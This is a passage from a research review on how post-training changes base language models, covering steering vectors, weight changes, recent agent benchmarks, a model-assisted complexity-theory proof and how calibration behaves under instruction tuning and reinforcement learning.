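The likely cause is in the training data. "Okay" opened 83 percent of the artificial reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training. Wang and colleagues repeated part of that training after replacing "okay" with "chicken" in the data. When forced to open with "Chicken," the model trained on the edited data reached 37.2 percent accuracy, compared with 2.4 percent for a model trained on the unedited data. It still reached 38.3 percent with "Okay," apparently because it had learned that association before mid-training. When the researchers also used "Okay," to introduce questions in the data, the model responded to that opening by writing another question, and accuracy fell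 to 0.2 percent.

The same held for instructions. After the researchers replaced "step by step" in the training data with "duck duck goose", the prompt "Think duck duck goose" gave 17 percent accuracy, and "Think step by step" gave 15 percent. These phrases cue a kind of text the model was trained on, whatever the words normally mean.

Wang and colleagues found that none of the openings they tried were effective for Llama 3.1 8B. Among models that do respond to an opening word, the useful word varies.

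### Steering the activations

Changes inside the network can have a similar effect. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a program adds to a model's activations at a chosen layer, without changing the weights. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used RL to train such vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A single vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and the fully RL-trained model.

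This vector mainly raised the probability that the response would begin with "To", and simply adding "To" to the prompt reproduced about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Zhang's experiment with Qwen3-4B, "To" was the opening that the RL model most often replaced with "Alright". Vectors at earlier layers worked differently. The one just before the last layer also favoured words about the process of solving, such as "calculations" where the base model would have written "solution".

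In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used steering vectors to rebuild the difference between a base model and its reasoning version. Their method, which they call constructive model diffing, separates the ability to carry out a type of reasoning step from the decision about when to take it.

Venhoff and colleagues identified the types of reasoning step using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to reconstruct activations from a few entries in a list of directions. They limited the list to between 5 and 15 entries and trained the autoencoders on the average activations of sentences in reasoning traces. Each entry then stood for a type of sentence, which a language model described from examples. For each type, the researchers trained a steering vector to make the base model's next token more like the reasoning model's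 at positions where their predictions differed.

The base model then wrote the answer while the reasoning model processed the same text. When the two models predicted different next tokens, the autoencoder selected the type of step from the reasoning model's activations, and the program added the matching vector to the base model's activations. The base model still generated the token, whereas in Zhang's hybrid the reasoning model supplied it.

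Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. These are the MATH-500 results for the three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reasoning model | Its training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |
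| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation by SFT | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |

Hybrids recovered about 76 percent of the gap for the four RL-trained models, averaged over three mathematics tests. The paper gives 11 percent for distilled models, but its results average to that only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8.5 percent.

For the RL-trained models, the program steered only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. Choosing the type of step at random cut the share recovered from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the hybrids worse than the base models.

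Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps that its base model can already carry out, while distillation also teaches new steps. The claim about RL has good support, although the reasoning model still decides where and how to steer, so the base model doesn't perform this well by itself. The claim about distillation is less certain because, as the researchers acknowledge, the vectors may fail to capture what distillation changed. Recovery also increased with size among the distilled models, from nothing in the two smallest to between 12 and 32 percent in the largest.

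### A reused direction for backtracking

Backtracking means abandoning a line of reasoning to try another. Ward, Lin and colleagues (*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, 2025) studied backtracking in a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They fed its reasoning traces to its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded the base model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each point where the trace backtracked. They then subtracted the average activation elsewhere to get a direction in activation space.

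Adding this direction to the distilled model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. The base model showed no such increase, either with this direction or with a similar one taken from the distilled model's activations (cosine similarity 0.74, where 1 means the same direction). Both models therefore represent something that precedes backtracking, but it leads to backtracking only in the distilled model.

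It isn't clear what the direction represents. It doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait", and it is often active when the model isn't about to backtrack, so Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals involved in backtracking.

This is also one of the pairs for which Venhoff's hybrid recovered essentially nothing. The two results are compatible, because distillation may have taught the model a new response to a representation the base model already had. Steering the base model along that representation would then not be enough to produce the behaviour.

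### How many weights change

RL also leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training with RL or preference methods such as DPO. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights were unchanged, and the figure for R1-Zero was 86 percent. After SFT, only 6 to 15 percent were unchanged.

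"Unchanged" here means the two stored values differ by no more than 0.00001. The models store weights in a 16-bit format, where a weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006. Rounding can erase smaller changes, so some weights counted as unchanged may have moved slightly during training.

The changed weights were spread across nearly all parts of the network. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, letting only these weights change. The resulting models were almost identical to those from the original runs and did at least as well on the tests.

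How many weights change seems to depend mainly on the text the model trains on. If the model gives a token probability p, the loss pushes on that token's logit with a strength of 1 − p, which is 0.01 for a token at 0.99 and 0.9 for a token at 0.1. Training on text the model would probably have written anyway therefore changes it little. SFT on its own correct answers left 91 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7 percent unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made almost no difference to how many weights changed.

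The 14 percent of weights that changed in R1-Zero amount to about 94 billion. Sinii's vector consists of only a few thousand numbers, yet it produced more than half of the RL gain in a smaller model. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

### What "the base model already knew it" can mean

In the integer problem, the base model could work out the overlap between the two families of solutions once the text raised the question. It almost never raised the question itself, and without that question all 16 attempts failed. In this sense, it is fair to say that the model "already knew" how to check for overlap, but not that it could already solve the problem reliably or that RL added nothing. Deciding what to check is part of solving a problem, and power sampling and fixed rules couldn't replace the RL model's decisions on AIME.

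Llama's activations contained a direction that a later model used for backtracking, but there is no sign that the base model could backtrack when steered along it. Finding a representation in a base model isn't enough to show that the model has the matching ability.

The phrase also doesn't specify where the base model learned something. Olmo had already trained on reasoning traces written by other models, so its response to "Okay" doesn't show that ordinary web text teaches a model to reason. In such a case, RL may be bringing out what developers deliberately trained into the model at an earlier stage. All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, except the comparison of weights, which included R1-Zero and a 70-billion-parameter model. Most of the tests were in mathematics.

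## What can today's post-trained models do, and how much of it comes from post-training?

A base model can't do a freelancer's job as it stands. It continues text, so it may write a plausible account of finished work instead of running a command, reading the result and trying again. The strongest models of late 2026 can keep up that cycle for days. They do so inside a harness, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the code that wraps around a model. The harness builds the prompts, runs the tools the model calls, feeds the results back and tracks the task. Any score on such work therefore measures the model and the harness together.

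### Paid projects and research tasks

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often judges find the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, gives these scores:

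| Model | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 20.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9 |

The best score rose more than 16-fold in 13 months, although Fable 5.2 still falls short on about six projects in ten. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

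OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often agents finish research tasks from the company's staff without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The mix of tasks also changed, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, so part of the rise may come from staff learning what to delegate. Results also vary widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

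Agents do worse when success is hard to define. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round of 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, with the same outcome. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

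### A result in theoretical computer science

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. A simple method sorts the list, then for each number looks for two others that bring the total to zero by moving inward from both ends. This takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps for n points.

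Most specialists believed that no method could lower either exponent by any fixed amount. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons: many people had tried and failed, and each problem has 15 to 20 equivalents, so a breakthrough on any one of them would have meant a breakthrough on all.

In October 2026, an internal Anthropic model proved the belief wrong for both problems. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplified and strengthened the model's proof. The exponent in the running time falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Ignoring constant factors, this saves less than 2 percent of the steps for 3SUM on a list of a billion numbers, and halving the steps would require a list of about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers. The result matters because theorists had used the two hypotheses to argue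 that many other problems have no faster solution either.

The proof uses known reductions that turn both problems into a search for triangles, or sets of three mutually linked points, in certain networks with few links. Matrix multiplication can find these triangles. If one matrix records the links from group A to group B and another records those from B to C, their product counts the two-step paths from A to C. A triangle exists wherever the two ends of such a path are also directly linked, so only the entries for directly linked pairs matter. The new method computes those entries faster when the groups differ greatly in size, using matrix multiplication techniques that Schönhage and Coppersmith published in 1981 and 1982.

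Vassilevska Williams had formulated the approach years earlier, and she and her student Shyan Akmal had tried it without success on other multiplication schemes. She later found that two prompts to Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1, both publicly available, were enough to get the result. The first prompt included Akmal's notes and Coppersmith's paper, with an instruction to combine them.

Mathematical output from models still needs checking. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI released a large set of results on October 6 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Proof-checking programs such as Lean can catch such errors. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which refutes another standard hardness assumption, includes a Lean proof of the model's result.

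### Five sources of gain

A new system may score higher because of a larger or better base model, mid-training, reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, or a better harness. Developers usually change several of these at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, calls the model "lightly looped", which suggests it runs some of its layers more than once per token. If so, its architecture changed too, and it can do more computation in sequence before writing anything.

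Separating the sources would require testing a base model and its finished version on the same tasks, with the same harness and computation limit. Developers rarely publish such comparisons for their strongest models, and Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 includes only finished models. The increase from 17.9 to 41.3 percent between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 could have come from any of the five sources. The version numbers suggest that the two models share a base model, but don't prove it. A higher effort setting probably didn't cause the increase, since Fable 5.2 ran at "high" effort and the other models ran at their highest available setting. Fable 5.2 could still have used more computation, because models can use different amounts at the same setting.

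Some public comparisons come closer to changing one thing at a time:

- **Base model.** Shao and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to several base models, and the gains differed greatly between them.
- **Mid-training.** Wang and colleagues changed a single word in Olmo's mid-training data, which changed the opening that led the model to reason well.
- **Reinforcement learning.** R1-Zero is the cleanest large example, since it went straight from base model to reinforcement learning, although its answers also grew longer.
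- **Computation per answer.** Yang gave the same models a higher token limit, and many apparent gains from reinforcement learning disappeared.
- **Harness.** OpenAI raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with two settings that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

Among closed models, OpenAI's first reasoning series comes closest to allowing a comparison with the base model held fixed. The Decoder reports that o1 and o3 were both built on GPT-4o. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, o1 scores 142.7 and o3, released four months later, scores 147.1. If so, the gain must have come mostly from later training and more computation per answer, but the scores don't show how much each contributed. Both models are far behind current ones.

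More computation can't explain every recent gain. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent in about 75. Time is only a rough measure of computation, since the models may run at different speeds or on different hardware.

Trends over time suggest that reinforcement learning has contributed to recent gains, but they don't isolate its effect. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically, as one would expect from reinforcement learning. But laboratories also targeted these fields in other ways, and Epoch AI dates the acceleration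 on its index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Better base models could account for some of the acceleration.

The gains from a stronger model and from the software around it also depend on each other. Anthropic found that keeping notes in files improved Fable 5's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved the earlier Opus 4.8's. A stronger model can also make helper software unnecessary. Earlier Claude models needed an elaborate set of it to play *Pokémon*, while Fable 5 finished a game from screenshots alone.

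Because the gain from reinforcement learning can depend on the base model, there may be no single correct way to divide the total gain between them. Suppose an agent completes 10 percent of its tasks. Either a better base model or more reinforcement learning would raise this to 20 percent, and both together would raise it to 60 percent. Reinforcement learning then adds 10 points if it is counted first and 40 if it is counted after the better base model.

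### What a new proof can show

Base models write sentences that nobody has written before, so a new proof's absence from the pretraining text doesn't by itself show that reinforcement learning goes beyond pretraining. To credit reinforcement learning, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools, computation and number of attempts, and find that it fails. If the mid-trained version also failed, that would rule out mid-training as the source.

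The number of attempts matters especially here because a laboratory needs to prove a theorem only once. Even a model that rarely succeeds will probably find a proof if it makes enough attempts, and a program like Lean can identify the correct one. A successful proof is therefore weak evidence of the model's reliability unless the developer also reports how many attempts failed.

Repeated sampling works less well for long proofs because errors compound. If a proof requires 500 correct decisions in a row, a model with a 98 percent chance of getting each one right succeeds about once in 24,000 attempts. At 95 percent, it succeeds about once in 140 billion. Whether a base model could find such a proof in practice therefore depends on small differences in per-decision accuracy, and nobody has published those rates for the strongest models.

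The opposing argument is that a large enough base model already contained the parts. The 3SUM result supports this, since the matrix techniques and the reductions were already in the literature, but experts knew them too and had not found the combination that worked. In the composition experiments, models that knew each part separately often needed further training to combine them. Supporters of the argument would need to show that the base model produces the right combination at a measurable rate, within a number of attempts fixed in advance. Without that limit, no result could disprove their claim, because a softmax gives every possible text some probability.

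In her two prompts, Vassilevska Williams chose the approach and the papers, and the models worked out the rest. This suggests that choosing what to combine was a large part of the difficulty. Similarly, in the AIME experiments, a few well-chosen tokens let a base model solve problems it otherwise failed. But the models Vassilevska Williams used had already gone through post-training, so we can't tell from her test what their base models could have done with the same help.

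The two arguments are compatible. Pretraining can supply the parts while reinforcement learning makes a useful combination likely enough to find.

### Why small models may mislead

Most of the controlled experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so their results may overstate or understate what post-training adds to larger models. Reinforcement learning could add more at scale because a better base model succeeds more often by chance, which gives training more successes to reinforce. DeepSeek's early failures with smaller models fit this explanation.

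But a larger base model may already solve more problems when given many attempts, which would leave less for reinforcement learning to add.

Most of the small experiments trained models on mathematics problems or puzzles with short answers, while recent large models also train on long tasks with tools. A failed software test gives the model information that wasn't in its prompt and that it might not have worked out by itself. Training can then reinforce good responses to such feedback, a skill that mathematics problems without tools don't exercise.

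Researchers could test the effect of size by repeating Yue's comparison on R1-Zero and its base model, whose weights are both public. Giving each model hundreds of attempts per problem and checking the reasoning would show whether the base model still catches up at 671 billion parameters. The test would be expensive, and it would not cover the long tool-based tasks on which the newest systems have improved most.

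## Are base models calibrated, and does post-training undo it?

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer option. It then grouped the options by probability and checked how often the options in each group were correct. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was much worse after post-training.

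On the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tried, the RLHF model was as accurate on average as the base model. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the training, so we can't tell from the graphs which part of it made calibration worse.

Multiple-choice questions suit a base model because the whole answer is one token, and pretraining directly trains the probability of the next token. They suit a chat model less well because it often opens with a word like "Sure", so its first token may not be an answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, which may itself cause some of the miscalibration. The format does seem to matter, since work reviewed in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that these models are significantly more confident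 in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when a user supplies it.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) repeated OpenAI's test on open models from several developers. The researchers allowed only the four answer letters as output, which rules out openings like "Sure". Instruction tuning still worsened calibration in most model families, though not in Mistral's. Many of the tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter whatever the question, which the researchers call polarization.

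A polarized model can get a good calibration score even when its probabilities don't help tell right answers from wrong ones. If it gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.98 on every question, its calibration error is 0.28 on a test where it is right 70 percent of the time, but zero on an easier test where it is right 98 percent of the time. Rescaling can't make these probabilities more informative, because answers with the same probability will still have the same probability afterward.

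Some post-trained models keep more information than that. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a base model as a reference to adjust the confidence of post-trained models, without access to the correct answers. This cut calibration error from 21.2 to 7.0 percent for GPT-4o, and from 25.2 to 5.4 percent for a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with SFT and DPO.

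### Fifty answers to one question

Token probabilities are harder to use when the answer is free text. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" 40 percent of the time, "It's Paris" 30 percent and "The capital of France is Paris" 25 percent. The model answers Paris 95 percent of the time, but its most likely wording has a probability of only 40 percent.

Length causes a second problem. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so a 500-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.98 has a total probability of about 0.00004, whether or not it is correct. Averaging per token gives 0.98, but that mostly measures how predictable the wording is.

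Sampling avoids both problems. If 35 of fifty answers about the capital of Australia mean Canberra, 10 Sydney and 5 Melbourne, the semantic confidence (the share of the most common meaning) is 0.7. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, popularised, applies the entropy formula to the shares of all the meanings:

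semantic entropy = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

If the 15 other answers had been 15 different cities, the semantic confidence would still be 0.7, but the entropy would be 1.42. Entropy therefore also measures how scattered the other answers are.

Researchers usually use another language model to check which answers mean the same thing. The results can be inconsistent. For instance, the model may match A with B and B with C but not A with C. Farquhar and colleagues therefore take the answers in order and compare each one with the first member of every existing group. An answer that matches none of them starts a new group.

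Semantic entropy was designed to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers that may change when the model is sampled again. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all fifty samples, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if every answer were right.

### Why predicting tokens could calibrate meanings

Pretraining never groups answers by meaning, so there is no obvious reason why semantic confidence should match accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose a reason in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

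Suppose that a base model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a large set of questions, but its most common answer is right on only 60 percent of them. One could lower the probability of every wording of that answer by the same factor, and raise everything else, until the confidence is 0.6. The part of the loss that depends on this choice would fall from

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

to

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

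The rest of the loss would stay the same, because the correction doesn't change the relative probabilities of the wordings of the top answer, or those of the other answers. The correction also requires no new knowledge about the questions. If training reliably makes improvements this simple, pretraining should remove the overconfidence.

However, a language model can't rescale whole answers. It only sets the probability of the next token, so it has to spread the correction over the tokens. Moving from 0.7 to 0.6 multiplies the odds of the top answer by 0.64. To get this result, the model must multiply the probability of each possible next token by

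1 − g + 0.64g

and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Here g is the chance that the finished answer will have the top meaning if it continues with that token. In the example about France, g is about 1 for "Paris", so its probability falls by 14 percent after rescaling. For "Rome", g is about 0, and its probability rises by a third. "The" leaves the answer open, so g is 0.7 and its probability doesn't change.

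The model therefore needs to predict, before writing its answer, how likely that answer is to have each possible meaning, without having to identify which answer is correct.

The full argument has three steps, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove only the last one completely:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict the meaning of its own answers, the correction is easy to learn. | Partly proved. A small circuit can compute the correction from such predictions, but training might not find it. |
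| Pretraining finds every easily learned correction that lowers the loss. | Assumed. Earlier work proved a weaker result about slightly larger networks. |
| If no such correction would lower the loss, the model is calibrated. | Proved. |

The last step relies on a theorem that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no correction of a certain kind would lower its average loss on them. These corrections rescale the probability of the most common answer by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence in it. The theorem holds for any way of grouping answers, and a more general version covers models that are only roughly calibrated.

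The theorem is about loss on the same questions used to measure calibration, but models are pretrained on much more than one set of trivia questions. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining data is varied enough for the result to carry over to a given question set. They would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, where the questions are chosen because people often get them wrong.

### Testing base and instruct models

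The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. RLHF, DPO and RLVR don't minimise cross-entropy, so the theory doesn't predict whether models trained with them will be calibrated. SFT should harm calibration less because it does minimise cross-entropy.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt included five examples that showed the model whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for math, a chain of thought. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and checked whether the most common one was right.

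Nearly all the base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models weren't better calibrated. A small model that has to answer a mathematics problem in one word is usually wrong, but its answers also vary a lot, so its confidence is low. Earlier studies had found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so the two kinds of calibration don't always improve together.

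Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. Comparing an instruct model with its base model doesn't show which stage of training was responsible, so the researchers also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained only with SFT were better calibrated, while a version trained with SFT and then DPO was significantly miscalibrated. This fits both the theory and the earlier finding that preference training exaggerates small majorities among raters. But the comparison covers only one series of 7-billion-parameter models, and the DPO stage also used different data.

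### Chain of thought and underconfidence

When the base models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Suppose a model solves each problem on 60 percent of its attempts and gives a different wrong answer each time it fails. If it attempts a problem fifty times, its most common answer is almost always right, but its semantic confidence is only 0.6.

Whether this counts as an error depends on how the model is used. Someone who draws a single answer has a 60 percent chance of getting the right one, so 0.6 is an accurate forecast. It is too low only for someone who draws many answers and takes the most common, which can raise accuracy a great deal, as it did for Olmo's base model on GSM8K.

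Pretraining can't easily remove this underconfidence, because the model would have to favour its eventual answer from the first word of the reasoning. On a hard problem, it can't predict that answer until it has done the working, which is also why chain of thought is useful.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models. The add-on had to predict, from the question alone, how the model's fifty answers would be distributed. They tested each model on GSM8K with three styles of answer, which gave 15 cases. The model was usually well calibrated where the add-on predicted its answers well. Nearly all the poor predictions came from the chain-of-thought cases, so the experiment mainly confirms that these cases differ from the rest. The one exception was the smallest model answering in full sentences. Its answers were also hard to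 predict and its calibration was poor, which is some evidence for the explanation beyond the chain-of-thought cases.

Instruct models that used chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. Written reasoning makes a model's answers vary more, while post-training tends to make them vary less, and which effect is stronger seems to depend on the problems.

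### What a reward for correctness does

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one "trains the answer, not the probability", as *SanSi* (2026) puts it. Suppose a model can't tell certain questions apart, and answer A is right for 60 percent of them and answer B for the rest. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.6 and earns an average reward of

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If the model always answers A, it earns an average reward of 0.6, the highest possible. Training for reward therefore raises the semantic confidence from 0.6 to 1, but the most common answer is still right for only 60 percent of the questions, so the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.4. A user who asks only once still benefits, because single answers are now right 60 percent of the time instead of 52 percent.

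A KL penalty reduces this effect only if it is strong enough. With the calibrated model as the reference and β = 0.1, the optimal probability of A is 0.92. At β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1, it is practically 1.

A model earns the full reward with any mixture of correct responses, so it could keep several correct ways of solving a problem. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states the stronger result that the best solution always puts all its probability on a single response, which isn't quite right. In practice, though, entropy collapse removes many of the correct alternatives.

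Ma and colleagues also explain how overconfidence could spread to new questions. A model's probabilities change gradually as the question changes, but a small change to a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one. So a model that has become nearly certain on its training problems will also be nearly certain on similar problems that it gets wrong.

After Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO on mathematics, with its long reasoning mode switched off, its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98 and varied much less between answers. Ordinary calibration error can fall simply because a model becomes more accurate, so the error measured here counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

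The same process can make sampling useless as a measure of uncertainty. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that a wrong attempt gets zero reward whether or not it agrees with the other wrong attempts. A model can therefore learn to repeat one wrong answer, and fifty samples of that answer will look as certain as fifty samples of a correct one.

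Their own measurements show much less damage than this argument suggests. They trained three models with RLVR on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts, and then tried them on three other sets of factual questions. The table gives the calibration errors:

| Model | HotpotQA, before RLVR | HotpotQA, after | Other three tests, before | Other three tests, after |
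|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.295 | 0.257 | 0.132 | 0.162 |
| Qwen | 0.305 | 0.301 | 0.244 | 0.243 |
| Mistral | 0.256 | 0.253 | 0.182 | 0.190 |

On HotpotQA, the Llama model's accuracy rose by 12 percentage points while its calibration error fell by only 4, so its confidence probably rose too. On the other tests, its accuracy hardly changed and its calibration got worse. The Qwen model barely changed.

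The starting models in this experiment had apparently already been instruction-tuned, which may have caused much of the loss of calibration. Yu and colleagues also measure confidence differently from Nakkiran. They convert semantic entropy into a confidence of exp(−entropy), which gives 0.45 for the fifty answers about Australia instead of 0.7. This figure is never higher than the share of the most common answer, so the two sets of calibration errors can't be compared directly.

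### Do reasoning models follow the pattern?

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) calls models trained with RLVR "systematically overconfident" and concludes that calibration has to be trained separately. Using a base model's confidence worked for GPT-4o but may not work for these models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that confidence derived this way was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models it tested.

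Other results don't fit this pattern. Müller and colleagues measured the probability that reasoning models gave to the final letter on multiple-choice questions, and found that it differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral were as polarized as instruct models. Qwen3 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 spread their probability more widely and were calibrated about as well as base models or better. The researchers observed that these models compared several options in their reasoning, while gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one early. They suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers don't publish enough detail to test it.

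The probability of the final letter is also a doubtful measure of confidence when a model has just written its reasoning. If the reasoning ends by choosing B, the next token will almost certainly be B, even if another attempt would have chosen C. Sampling several complete attempts captures that uncertainty.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* that post-training made Qwen3 models better calibrated on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and that switching on the reasoning mode improved calibration further. They measured confidence by the average probability per token and by what the models expressed in words or numbers, not by sampling repeated answers. The average probability per token is high for any fluent text, so a rise in the model's accuracy can by itself bring that accuracy closer to the average. But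 post-training also made the confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the rise in accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

Whether a model reasons may matter little for simple questions. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between instruct and reasoning models on short factual questions, probably because such questions take few steps to answer.

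The strongest counterexample is a second experiment by Müller and colleagues, in which 12 instruct and reasoning models wrote 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions. The researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt and measured how often they agreed. This agreement matched accuracy well across model families, even on problems that needed long reasoning, but token probabilities and the models' stated confidence did not. Nakkiran's theory allows for this result but does not predict it.

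Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. On multiple-choice questions, Müller's models judged each of the four options separately as right or wrong, and rejecting an obviously wrong option is easier than answering an open question. One of Müller's summary measures was the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be perfect even if a model is 20 points too confident at every level. But Müller also reports graphs in which confidence and accuracy agree closely, and the arithmetic problems required open answers, as Nakkiran's questions did.

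This experiment excluded base models because they couldn't follow the instructions well enough. It therefore shows that agreement between samples can be a useful guide after post-training, but not whether the same models were better calibrated before it.

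## Do models represent their own uncertainty, and can they report it?

Agreement between sampled answers shows only over many runs, but a model might also carry information about its own reliability within a single run. The claim that a model "knows when it doesn't know" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations carry information about whether an answer is right. | A probe that predicts correctness on new questions |
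| The model uses this information. | An intervention that changes the information and, as a result, the model's behaviour |
| The model's words report it. | Stated confidence that matches the internal signal, and changes when researchers change the signal |

### Reading correctness from the activations

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced two measures that much later work builds on. For P(True), the model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that it is true. Its estimates improved when it saw several of its own sampled answers before judging one. For P(IK), short for "I know", researchers train the model to predict whether it can answer a question, without reference to any particular answer. The model predicted this well and its ability partly generalized to new tasks, though its predictions were less well calibrated there.

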